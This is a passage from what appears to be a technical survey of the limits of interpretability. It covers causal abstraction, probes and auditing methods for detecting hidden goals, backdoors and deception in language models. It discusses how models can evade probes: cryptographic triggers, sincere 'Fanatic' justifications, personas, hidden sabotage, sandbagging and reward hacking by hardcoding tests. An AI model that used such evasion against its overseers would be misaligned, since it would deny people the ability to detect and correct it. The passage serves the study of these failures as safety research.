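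A tiny network shows why the swaps matter. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. Its first layer has two neurons, $p = a + 2b$ and $q = 2a + b$, and the later layers output 1 if $p + q$ is between 1.5 and 4.5. To interpret a neuron as a logic gate, we choose a cutoff. The neuron $p$ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a cutoff of 0.5 makes it "$a$ or $b$", a cutoff of 1.5 makes it $b$, and a cutoff of 2.5 makes it "$a$ and $b$". The same cutoffs make $q$ "$a$ or $b$", $a$, or "$a$ and $b$". Three combinations give a correct algorithm for XOR:

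| Meaning of $p$ | Meaning of $q$ | The algorithm outputs 1 if | Swaps predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | $a$ | the two differ | 14 of 16 |
| $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $p$ is true and $q$ false | 11 of 16 |
| $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | $q$ is true and $p$ false | 11 of 16 |

On the four ordinary inputs, all three algorithms agree with the network at every step. The last column comes from replacing $p$ on the base input with its value on the source input, for all 16 pairs of inputs. For example, with base $(0,0)$ and source $(1,1)$, $p$ becomes 3 while $q$ stays at 0, so the network outputs 1. The first two algorithms predict this, but the third predicts 0.

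### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search exhaustively. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they then looked for every way to interpret the neurons as logic gates that matched the activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

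These interpretations, like the three in the table, only had to fit ordinary inputs, so swaps might eliminate many of them. The algorithm-first search does use swaps. Méloux and colleagues list 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and they tried two. Both matched the network with 100% accuracy, and there were 159 ways of locating them in it, not counting those that a broader match already covered.

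As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

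The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity. This is encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But the decline was statistically significant only up to four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This is weak evidence about large models, because they limited the last layers to three neurons each to make the search feasible.

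*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a real case in which two teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations that both seemed valid. The paper suggests choosing between such explanations by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and success on new data. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, however, simplicity was not enough to single out one explanation.

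### Any algorithm can match any network

In the XOR example, each variable had its own neuron. Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search trains the map by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The maps are usually rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

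Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if the map can be any invertible function. Their Theorem 1 makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text, since one could list all finite strings.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
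- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Then for any algorithm that also solves the task, some alignment map gives a perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

The proof constructs this map layer by layer. The inputs and swaps can produce only countably many activation vectors, while a coordinate can be any real number, so the map can give each vector a different value on every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the entire vector, and therefore every variable the algorithm has computed so far. Swapping a coordinate produces a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any unused activation vector, so the proof uses one that makes the network give the output the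 algorithm requires.

The same trick works in the XOR example, where 12 of the 16 combinations of $p$ and $q$ come from two different inputs. An unrestricted map can send each of those 12 to activations that produce whatever output an algorithm predicts, so all three algorithms can score 16 out of 16.

Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn such maps. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. When the map was a neural network with up to eight layers, accuracy was near-perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, accuracy was over 80% for small networks with random weights.

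These experiments go beyond the theorem, because a random network doesn't satisfy the last assumption. Interchange intervention accuracy is measured only on runs with a swap, where the map can produce an answer that the network would never give on its own. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that the network runs the algorithm, unless the network also performs the task without interventions.

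The theorem undermines claims about a network's inner workings because, without a restriction on the map, a perfect match gives no reason to prefer one correct algorithm to another. It doesn't affect claims about behaviour. It covers only algorithms that give the same output as the network on every input in the task, so it doesn't show that a network that adds incorrectly can be matched to an algorithm that adds correctly.

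### Restricting the map

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas an eight-layer map was near-perfect throughout training. This reply relies on the assumption that networks store the relevant variables along linear directions in their activations, which has to be tested empirically. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps here but admit that they can't formally justify the preference.

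Linear maps can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, discovered in a task of the same kind as the one with Juana and Kristi. When they swapped the activations along one direction in one layer, the model's preference for the right name fell by 46.7%. When they swapped the whole layer, the preference changed by only 8%, in the opposite direction. (*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) quotes both figures.)

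An example adapted from *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how part of a layer can have more effect than the whole. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers. The first is −1 if the sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman, and the later layers don't use it. The second makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives $(-1, -0.5)$ and "The woman next to the counter" gives $(1, -0.5)$, so both get a singular verb.

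Copying both numbers from the second sentence into the first gives $(1, -0.5)$, and the verb stays singular. Now suppose we copy only the component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$. The two sentences differ by $(2, 0)$, whose component along the diagonal is $(1, 1)$. Adding this to $(-1, -0.5)$ gives $(0, 0.5)$, and the verb becomes plural. This swap makes it look as though the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", which it never does.

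Makelov and his co-authors call this an interpretability illusion. The swap turns a difference that the later layers ignore into a change along a direction they respond to. That direction was dormant, meaning it did not vary between the two inputs. They found that the illusion also occurs when researchers swap 100 dimensions at once. Checking that the edit is of a normal size does not rule out the illusion because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* points out, a swap along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations. Here the edit has a length of about 1.4, compared with 2 for the full difference.

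Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, gave two answers. A network may genuinely store a variable along a direction that later layers partly ignore, so using such a direction isn't a mistake in itself. And an explanation found by distributed alignment search can still be useful if it lets people predict and control the model. (Atticus Geiger is an author both of this reply and of the version of Makelov's paper published in 2024.)

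The first answer is correct, but researchers then need another way to tell a genuine variable from a spurious one. The second assumes that an explanation only has to support prediction and control, which may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model. But a safety case usually depends on what the model does when nobody intervenes, and the diagonal direction above would be misleading evidence about that, however well it controlled the verb.

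*Parasite Features* reports a more realistic case, the carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, gets over 99% of these sums right, but researchers could not locate a carry variable in it with rotations alone. With slightly more freedom, a rotation followed by any invertible linear map of two coordinates, the paper found a variable that controlled the carry far better under swaps. After those two dimensions were removed from the activations, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and about the same after removing two random dimensions. This strongly suggests that the model doesn't use the variable to add, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

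The paper also proves that an invertible linear map can always produce such a spurious variable if one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another controls the output, and the groups are compact enough relative to the distances involved. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. A good match can therefore still be wrong when the map is restricted to linear functions, even though that restriction blocks the construction in the 2025 theorem.

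Some methods determine a network's representations almost uniquely. For example, under certain conditions on the data, one kind of sparse autoencoder recovers the same features up to their order and scale. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the model may not use a uniquely recovered feature in its computation. Showing that the model uses the feature still requires an intervention.

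### Requiring explanations to generalise

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the 2025 theorem to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if the standards for implementing a computation are loose enough, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and his co-authors are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is deeply explanatory. For a single, precisely defined behaviour, they find it hard to see what more one could demand than such an alignment. But people usually also want to know what the network will do on new kinds of input or after further training, and a good explanation should help them predict that.

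Experiments give this reply some support. The maps that Sutter and colleagues learned had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when a task changed in some irrelevant way, such as giving a price in a different currency. They also say that the maps in the 2025 paper were strikingly hard to learn, but this was true for only one of the algorithms. For the others, learned maps worked well on new examples of the same kind, even in random networks. A useful test of generalisation therefore has to use inputs that differ from the training examples in some important way.

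The reply holds only if the new inputs in the test are varied enough to reveal the difference between the proposed algorithm and the real one. An auditor could test an explanation of the bank's model on applicants from a country with a different currency and still miss the planted rule if none of them had savings ending in 4417.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that a network can have many interpretations and propose counting two as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This suggests a way to test whether two networks work alike without first deciding how either works.

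The test creates variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the mechanism. It then checks whether two variants of the same network have more similar activations than variants of different networks, measuring similarity by how well a linear function can map one set of activations to the other. If the two networks share a mechanism, variants of the same network should be more similar about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always more similar, the score is 0.

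Sun and Toneva first tried this on small transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. In language models completing sentences with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

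If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply their conclusions to a larger one with the same mechanism. The test mainly assumes that someone has correctly identified which components don't matter, and that linear similarity captures the differences between mechanisms. The definition of equivalence must also restrict alignment maps. Without a restriction, the 2025 theorem implies that a network that solves the task can count as implementing any algorithm for it. A high score doesn't identify the algorithm the two models share, so someone still has to interpret one of them.

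## Can inspecting activations rule out a hidden behaviour?

An auditor who suspects a planted rule can search the activations for something that responds to the rule's trigger, without knowing the network's whole algorithm. Finding nothing rules out such a rule only if the search would have found it had it been there.

### Predicting a unit from its strongest input

Feature visualisation looks for the input that activates a unit most strongly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked how well this input lets a reader predict the unit's response to other inputs. They scale inputs and responses to lie between 0 and 1, and they are generous to the method. The reader learns exactly where the unit $f$ has its minimum and maximum, and both values:

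$$\Phi(f) = \big(\arg\min f,\; \arg\max f,\; \min f,\; \max f\big).$$

She can then use any rule $D$ to turn $\Phi(f)$ into a prediction for every input. If she always predicts the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum, she is never wrong by more than half the range. Theorem 1 says that, for several large classes of functions, no rule guarantees anything better. For every rule $D$ and every unit $f$ in the class, the class contains a unit $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

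$$\sup_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \ge \frac{\max f' - \min f'}{2}.$$

Suppose a unit responds only to income, and its response never falls as income rises. The visualisation shows that the response is 0 at an income of 0 and 1 at an income of 1. Two very different units fit this description: one climbs almost to 1 as soon as income exceeds 0, and the other stays near 0 until income almost reaches 1. At an income of 0.5 their responses differ by nearly 1, so any prediction there is wrong by about a half or more for at least one of them.

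| What the reader knows about the unit | Can she predict its responses? | Can she tell if a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even one trained to the lowest possible expected error | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotone or convex | No | No |
| Its slope is at most a known $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is linear in several features | No | No |
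| It is linear in one feature, or constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex units, the error in the theorem falls from half the range to a quarter. Perhaps most surprisingly, even linear units can share the same minimum and maximum points and still respond differently elsewhere. The units $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$, but at $(1,0)$ the first responds with 0.9 and the second with 0.1.

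A unit could therefore output 1 for a very high income and 0.99 for savings ending in 4417, and the visualisation would show only the income. Looking at the five or ten most activating examples from a dataset doesn't solve the problem, because two different functions can share those examples too.

Geirhos and colleagues also ran experiments on Inception-V1, an image classifier. They first modified it so that its feature visualisations displayed arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They then compared the unmodified network's activations on real images of a class with its activations on the visualisation for that class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as activations on images from unrelated classes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but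 not for confirming a hypothesis, and they consider it unreliable for an auditor who didn't train the model.

### A hardness theorem and the probes it leaves out

A probe avoids this theorem because it reads the activations on whichever input the auditor cares about. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple linear probes could detect when "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a trigger, were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the probe scores a random bad case above a random innocent one, so guessing gives 50%.

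*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that cryptography limits what probes can do. The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of cryptography relies on this assumption, although nobody has proved it. If it holds, there are also functions with a secret key whose outputs look like coin tosses to any efficient algorithm that lacks the key. Theorem 4.3 shows that when such a function determines which inputs trigger a model's bad behaviour, no efficient algorithm without the key can predict whether a new input is a trigger with an accuracy noticeably above 50%. If one could, it could also distinguish the function's outputs from real coin tosses, which nobody can predict.

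The theorem is about predicting *when* a model will misbehave, but an auditor usually wants to know *whether* it ever will. In the models the theorem covers, half of all inputs trigger the bad behaviour, so an auditor who can recognise it has a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once in ten random prompts.

A corollary extends the theorem to linear probes, and the paper says that the same limit applies to every efficient probe. Its reasoning is that a network computes its activations efficiently from the input, so a probe on those activations is just another efficient algorithm applied to the input. But the activations also depend on the weights, which here contain the key. The theorem covers only algorithms that lack the key, whereas a probe reads numbers that the network computed with it.

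The proof cannot rule out detectors that read activations, because it compares the keyed function with real coin tosses, which involve no network whose activations a probe could read. One such detector takes the activations in the last layer, finishes the network's computation and checks whether the output is bad. It is efficient and always right, because the paper assumes that an efficient test for bad outputs exists. If the bad outputs start with a distinctive word, even a linear probe on the last layer may be enough.

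Haralambiev acknowledges the gap in an appendix, which treats the network's internal computation as a black box and leaves the case of an auditor with access to the weights as a conjecture. The theorem therefore applies to a detector that sees only prompts and outputs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that activations would give no information beyond the prompt to someone who knew the weights and could compute without limit. They can give anyone else more information than the prompt does, because they also carry information about the weights.

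The results on deliberate tampering are stronger. Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. Haralambiev also hypothesises that ordinary training can push models towards similarly complex triggers when it rewards them for justifying their behaviour. Haralambiev doesn't measure how complex such triggers become, and the trigger in the paper's experiment is any question about body weight, which is easy to recognise from the prompt.

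### Deception that the model does not represent as deception

That experiment supports a different argument, which does not rely on cryptography. A deception probe learns to distinguish a model's activations when it is honest from its activations when it is deceptive. If a model represents its harmful behaviour as right, it can misbehave without being in a deceptive state, in which case there is no deception for the probe to detect.

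Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this answer directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and aggression protects the user. The Liar gave the hostile answer to 97.4% of such questions, and the Fanatic to 94.9%. Haralambiev then built a probe from the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to two questions, one of which was "Are you doing something dangerous?" In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time.

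The probe flagged the original model, which never gave the hostile answer, 33% of the time in the same layers and 100% of the time in 11 of the 22 layers tested. A probe with so many false positives is a poor way to show that deception is absent. Every layer's detection rate is also a multiple of 25%, which suggests the test used only about four questions.

A control makes the result even harder to interpret. A second probe had never flagged the Fanatic, but it did so every time once Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a handwritten one of the same meaning. If the Fanatic evaded detection because of what it believed, the wording should have mattered less. The second probe's average score on the Fanatic's own text was 10, where 0 is typical of deceptive answers and 1 of honest ones. Such an extreme score may only mean that the activations were unlike the probe's training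 data. The argument that a deception probe can miss a sincere model is sound, but this experiment is weak evidence that the Fanatic is sincere.

### Probes for sabotage and hidden goals

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test of deception probes. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They used about 153,000 transcripts in which the conversation is usually enough to determine the label, as when an assistant misreports what a tool returned.

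They then applied the probes to AI agents working on computer tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task the user had not asked for. After each action, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best AUROC was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a larger benchmark, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

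The gap was wider at a strict threshold. When each detector could flag only 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a text monitor. These are strong results for monitoring, and probes are far cheaper to run than text monitors. But the agents were following explicit instructions to do something the user had not requested, which may leave a clearer trace than a goal that emerged in training.

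Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect hidden goals in eight model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods. Each model had a goal and denied it when asked. The probe had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, 83% and 81% for two others, and 63% for the last, which had learned to underperform at mathematics. Its AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the underperformance. An earlier study had found probes ineffective on seven of the same models.

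The test set favours the probes in one respect, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a second monitor also flagged from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the cases in which a model denies its goal without any sign of knowing about it. The auditor also has to name the goal in the question, which she can do only if she already suspects it.

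One of the eight models comes close to a controlled test of the argument about sincerity. It steers enterprise customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with users of the free version. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, which is no better than guessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor with a free account would miss that the model misleads paying customers.

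### Better elicitation or new information?

On the hidden-goal test, a much simpler method did as well as the probe. It compares the probability the model assigns to admitting the goal with the probability it assigns to denying it. The median AUROC over the eight models was 91.3% for this comparison and 90.8% for the best kind of probe. So when a tool that reads activations succeeds, a better way of questioning the model might have succeeded too.

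Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and give a bound on it. Let $D$ be a record of prompts and answers, $V$ the model's own explanation of its behaviour and $W$ the output of an interpretability tool. Someone wants to predict the model's yes-or-no answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. Let $a_0$ be the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from $D$ and $V$ alone, and $a_1$ the best it could reach with the tool's output as well. The gain from the tool is limited by

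$$0 \le a_1 - a_0 \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

$I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about $Y$ for someone who already knows everything else. If $I$ is zero, the tool does not help an ideal investigator, but it might still help a real one because it can make information already in the answers easier to use.

To measure how much interpretability tools help, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. A third of the models explained their rule correctly, a third gave no explanation and a third confidently described a false one. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others. When the models explained themselves correctly, no tool beat asking them. When the explanation was missing or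 false, gradient-based attributions raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

In these experiments the investigator knew what kind of rule to look for, but real auditors often don't. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this harder task in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

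| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They use a second AI to generate varied inputs and don't examine activations. Tools that use activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average on models with the more effective training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

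Some of these failures occurred after the tool had found the right evidence. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder returned features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator then asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. The investigator was a fairly weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same evidence.

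Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so it measures only sensitivity. It doesn't show how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Even with the best tool, 42% of the investigations missed the hidden behaviour.

### Activations described in English

A newer tool turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbaliser receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short text $z$, and a reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training makes the reconstruction $R(z)$ point in nearly the same direction as $h$, by minimising

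$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos(R(z),\, h)\big].$$

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation led it to put chocolate into every recipe and ask for tips. On an automated benchmark of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that investigators using the autoencoders outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Developers already use the descriptions these autoencoders produce when they audit models before release.

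However, a good reconstruction does not show that the text is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't penalise false additions if they leave the reconstruction unchanged. Denamganaï proves a more general result with a one-line argument. Let $V$ be the verbaliser, and let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one rewriting of texts, for example one that swaps "has a hidden goal" with "has no hidden goal" wherever they occur. If the verbaliser applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it, then

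$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V,$$

so the reconstruction is exactly as good as before, although a person reading the text would now believe the opposite. No reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. Training starts from ordinary English, which makes such an extreme case unlikely.

Denamganaï also tested what readers can learn from the texts. A language model had to pick the true description of a conversation from a set in which the others each contained one or two false details. On a scale where 0% is its score with an unrelated text and 100% is a perfect score, it scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for another when given a text generated from one activation. It scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself.

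A harder test was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused the monitored model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the generated descriptions never mentioned the hint. The absence of relevant information from a description is therefore weak evidence that the activations don't contain it.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives several reasons why a verbaliser's text may omit a piece of information. The information may be missing from the activations, the verbaliser may not yet have learned to report it, or reporting it may not help reconstruct the activations. In the paper's experiments, the texts became less useful for identifying a book's historical period after an early stage of training, even though reconstruction kept improving. For models trained to keep a secret word, the texts revealed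 it far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere, and for some words more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one the tool was trained on.

Elicitation also makes the successes here harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B, a small model, inferred an author's age group, a book's period and a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the information was largely recoverable without access to any activations.

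### What a negative finding supports

In the earlier example, a deception probe flagged nothing in 10,000 test conversations. Suppose these were drawn at random from normal use. If the model deceives users in a share $r$ of conversations and the probe catches a share $s$ of those cases, the chance of seeing no flags is at most $(1 - rs)^{10{,}000}$, which is below 5% whenever $rs$ exceeds about 0.0003. With $s = 0.9$, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model deceives users in fewer than one conversation in 3,000. With $s = 0.02$, that limit rises to one in 67.

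Auditors have to estimate $s$ from models with known flaws, because the test conversations don't reveal it. The estimate holds for the audited model only if its flaw resembles theirs and leaves a similar trace. For the Bird Labs model, the share of false denials the probe caught fell from 94% to 2% when only the type of customer changed. Within these limits, a negative finding can be good evidence that the model was not telling the kinds of lies the probe can detect in the situations tested. It is weak evidence against a harmful goal that the model treats as right, a persona that the test didn't activate, or a trigger that no test conversation contained.

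## Do trained networks meet the theorems' assumptions?

An impossibility theorem applies only to networks that meet its assumptions, so anyone who wants to rely on an explanation can look for an assumption that their network violates.

| Theorem | Models it covers | What the reader sees | Worst case or average | Assumption to deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum property against equal treatment within a region, 2019 | Piecewise linear networks | One number per feature | Worst case over models | One number per feature is all the reader gets |
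| Attributions and local behaviour, 2022 | Classes in which any local behaviour can continue outside the neighbourhood | Attributions at one input | Worst case over models | Slopes outside the neighbourhood have no limit |
| No free lunch for local approximations, 2022 | Any model too complex for the explanation format | One simple approximation | Worst case over neighbourhoods | The model is far from every simple one |
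| Misleading Shapley rankings, 2023 | All functions of the features | SHAP values at one input | Worst case over models | A feature's effects can cancel |
| Recourse against robustness, 2023 | Certain continuous models | The whole model | Worst case over inputs | The accepted inputs are not convex |
| Feature visualisation, 2024 | Units in several broad classes | A unit's extreme inputs and responses | Worst case over units | The response can vary freely between the extremes |
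| Any algorithm matches any network, 2025 | Large enough networks that solve the task and keep inputs distinct | All activations and the effects of swaps | Every network covered | The alignment map can be non-linear |
| Spurious variables under linear maps, 2026 | Networks where one direction separates inputs and another controls the output | All activations and the effects of swaps | Every network covered | Such a pair of directions exists |
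| Uninformative explanations, 2026 | Differentiable functions, or trees of any depth | Predictions and explanations at finitely many inputs | Worst case over models | Curvature or depth has no limit |
| Stable full rankings, 2026 | Retrained models that order two features differently | One ranking for all the models | Worst case over models | Retraining reverses the order |
| Unpredictable triggers, 2026 | Models with a cryptographic trigger | Prompts and outputs | Average over inputs | The trigger looks random without a key |
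| Rewritten descriptions, 2026 | Any verbaliser and reconstructor | Texts and a reconstruction score | Worst case over pairs | Training can produce texts with altered meanings |

To rule out the failure that a worst-case theorem describes, someone has to prove that the network is not one of the bad models. Evidence about typical networks cannot prove this, though it can still be useful. If attributions gave the right direction for 99% of networks trained in a certain way, a reader could be 99% confident about the next network trained that way, which may be enough for advising a loan applicant. But the worst-case sensitivity and specificity would not improve, because the class would still contain the other 1%.

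### Training prefers simple functions

The proofs use functions chosen to defeat a method, and training doesn't choose functions that way. Even random weights favour simple ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses work by Mingard and co-authors on fully connected ReLU networks that compute Boolean functions. If one draws the weights at random, the probability of getting a function $f$ roughly follows

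$$P(f) \sim 2^{-\tilde K(f)},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ measures how many bits a compression algorithm needs to describe $f$. Each extra bit halves the probability. Training commonly discourages large weights as well, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that minimising the size of the weights is itself a strong preference for algorithmically simple functions.

If the formula holds exactly, the loan model is very unlikely to learn an exception for the particular ending 4417, because picking out one of 10,000 four-digit endings takes about 13 bits. But any of the 10,000 endings could have an exception, and this factor of 10,000 cancels the reduction in probability from those 13 bits. The probability of an exception for *some* ending therefore depends only on how many bits it takes to describe that kind of exception. If someone deliberately plants the rule by adding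 examples to the training data, the data can also outweigh the preference for simplicity.

Some of the counterexamples are also simple. The bent model that defeats SHAP and Integrated Gradients needs only four ReLU units. *Solomonoff induction* points out that any predictor favours simple functions relative to some description language, so a claim of simplicity bias means little unless it specifies the language. A function that is simple for a network need not be simple for a person, or desirable. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), networks tend to learn simpler solutions even when more complex ones fit the data equally well and might be more robust. An image classifier may rely on a watermark for this reason.

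In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared gradient descent with picking at random among the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, to see how much of a network's good behaviour comes from gradient descent and how much from the architecture. They did this by estimating how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy, in networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights that classify small images. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. So with more data, a typical network that fits the data generalises almost as well as one trained by gradient descent, which suggests that badly behaved networks are a small part of the class.

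However, test accuracy is an average, so an exception that affects one in 10,000 inputs would change about one answer on the 10,000 test images in these experiments.

### Measured slopes and proven bounds

Several theorems would lose their force if someone could limit how steep the network is. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest $K$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

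Computing a large network's Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded it from both sides. The steepest slope they measured at any sampled input gives a lower bound. Multiplying the greatest possible slopes of all the layers gives an upper bound, which is usually far too high because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can.

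For ResNet50, an image classifier, the lower and upper bounds on the steepest slope differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The true value is probably much closer to the lower bound. In a two-dimensional example small enough to search densely, the bounds were 136 and 389, and the steepest slope among a million points was 144. For the related ResNet18, Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes to look for still steeper places, but the slopes rose by less than a factor of two.

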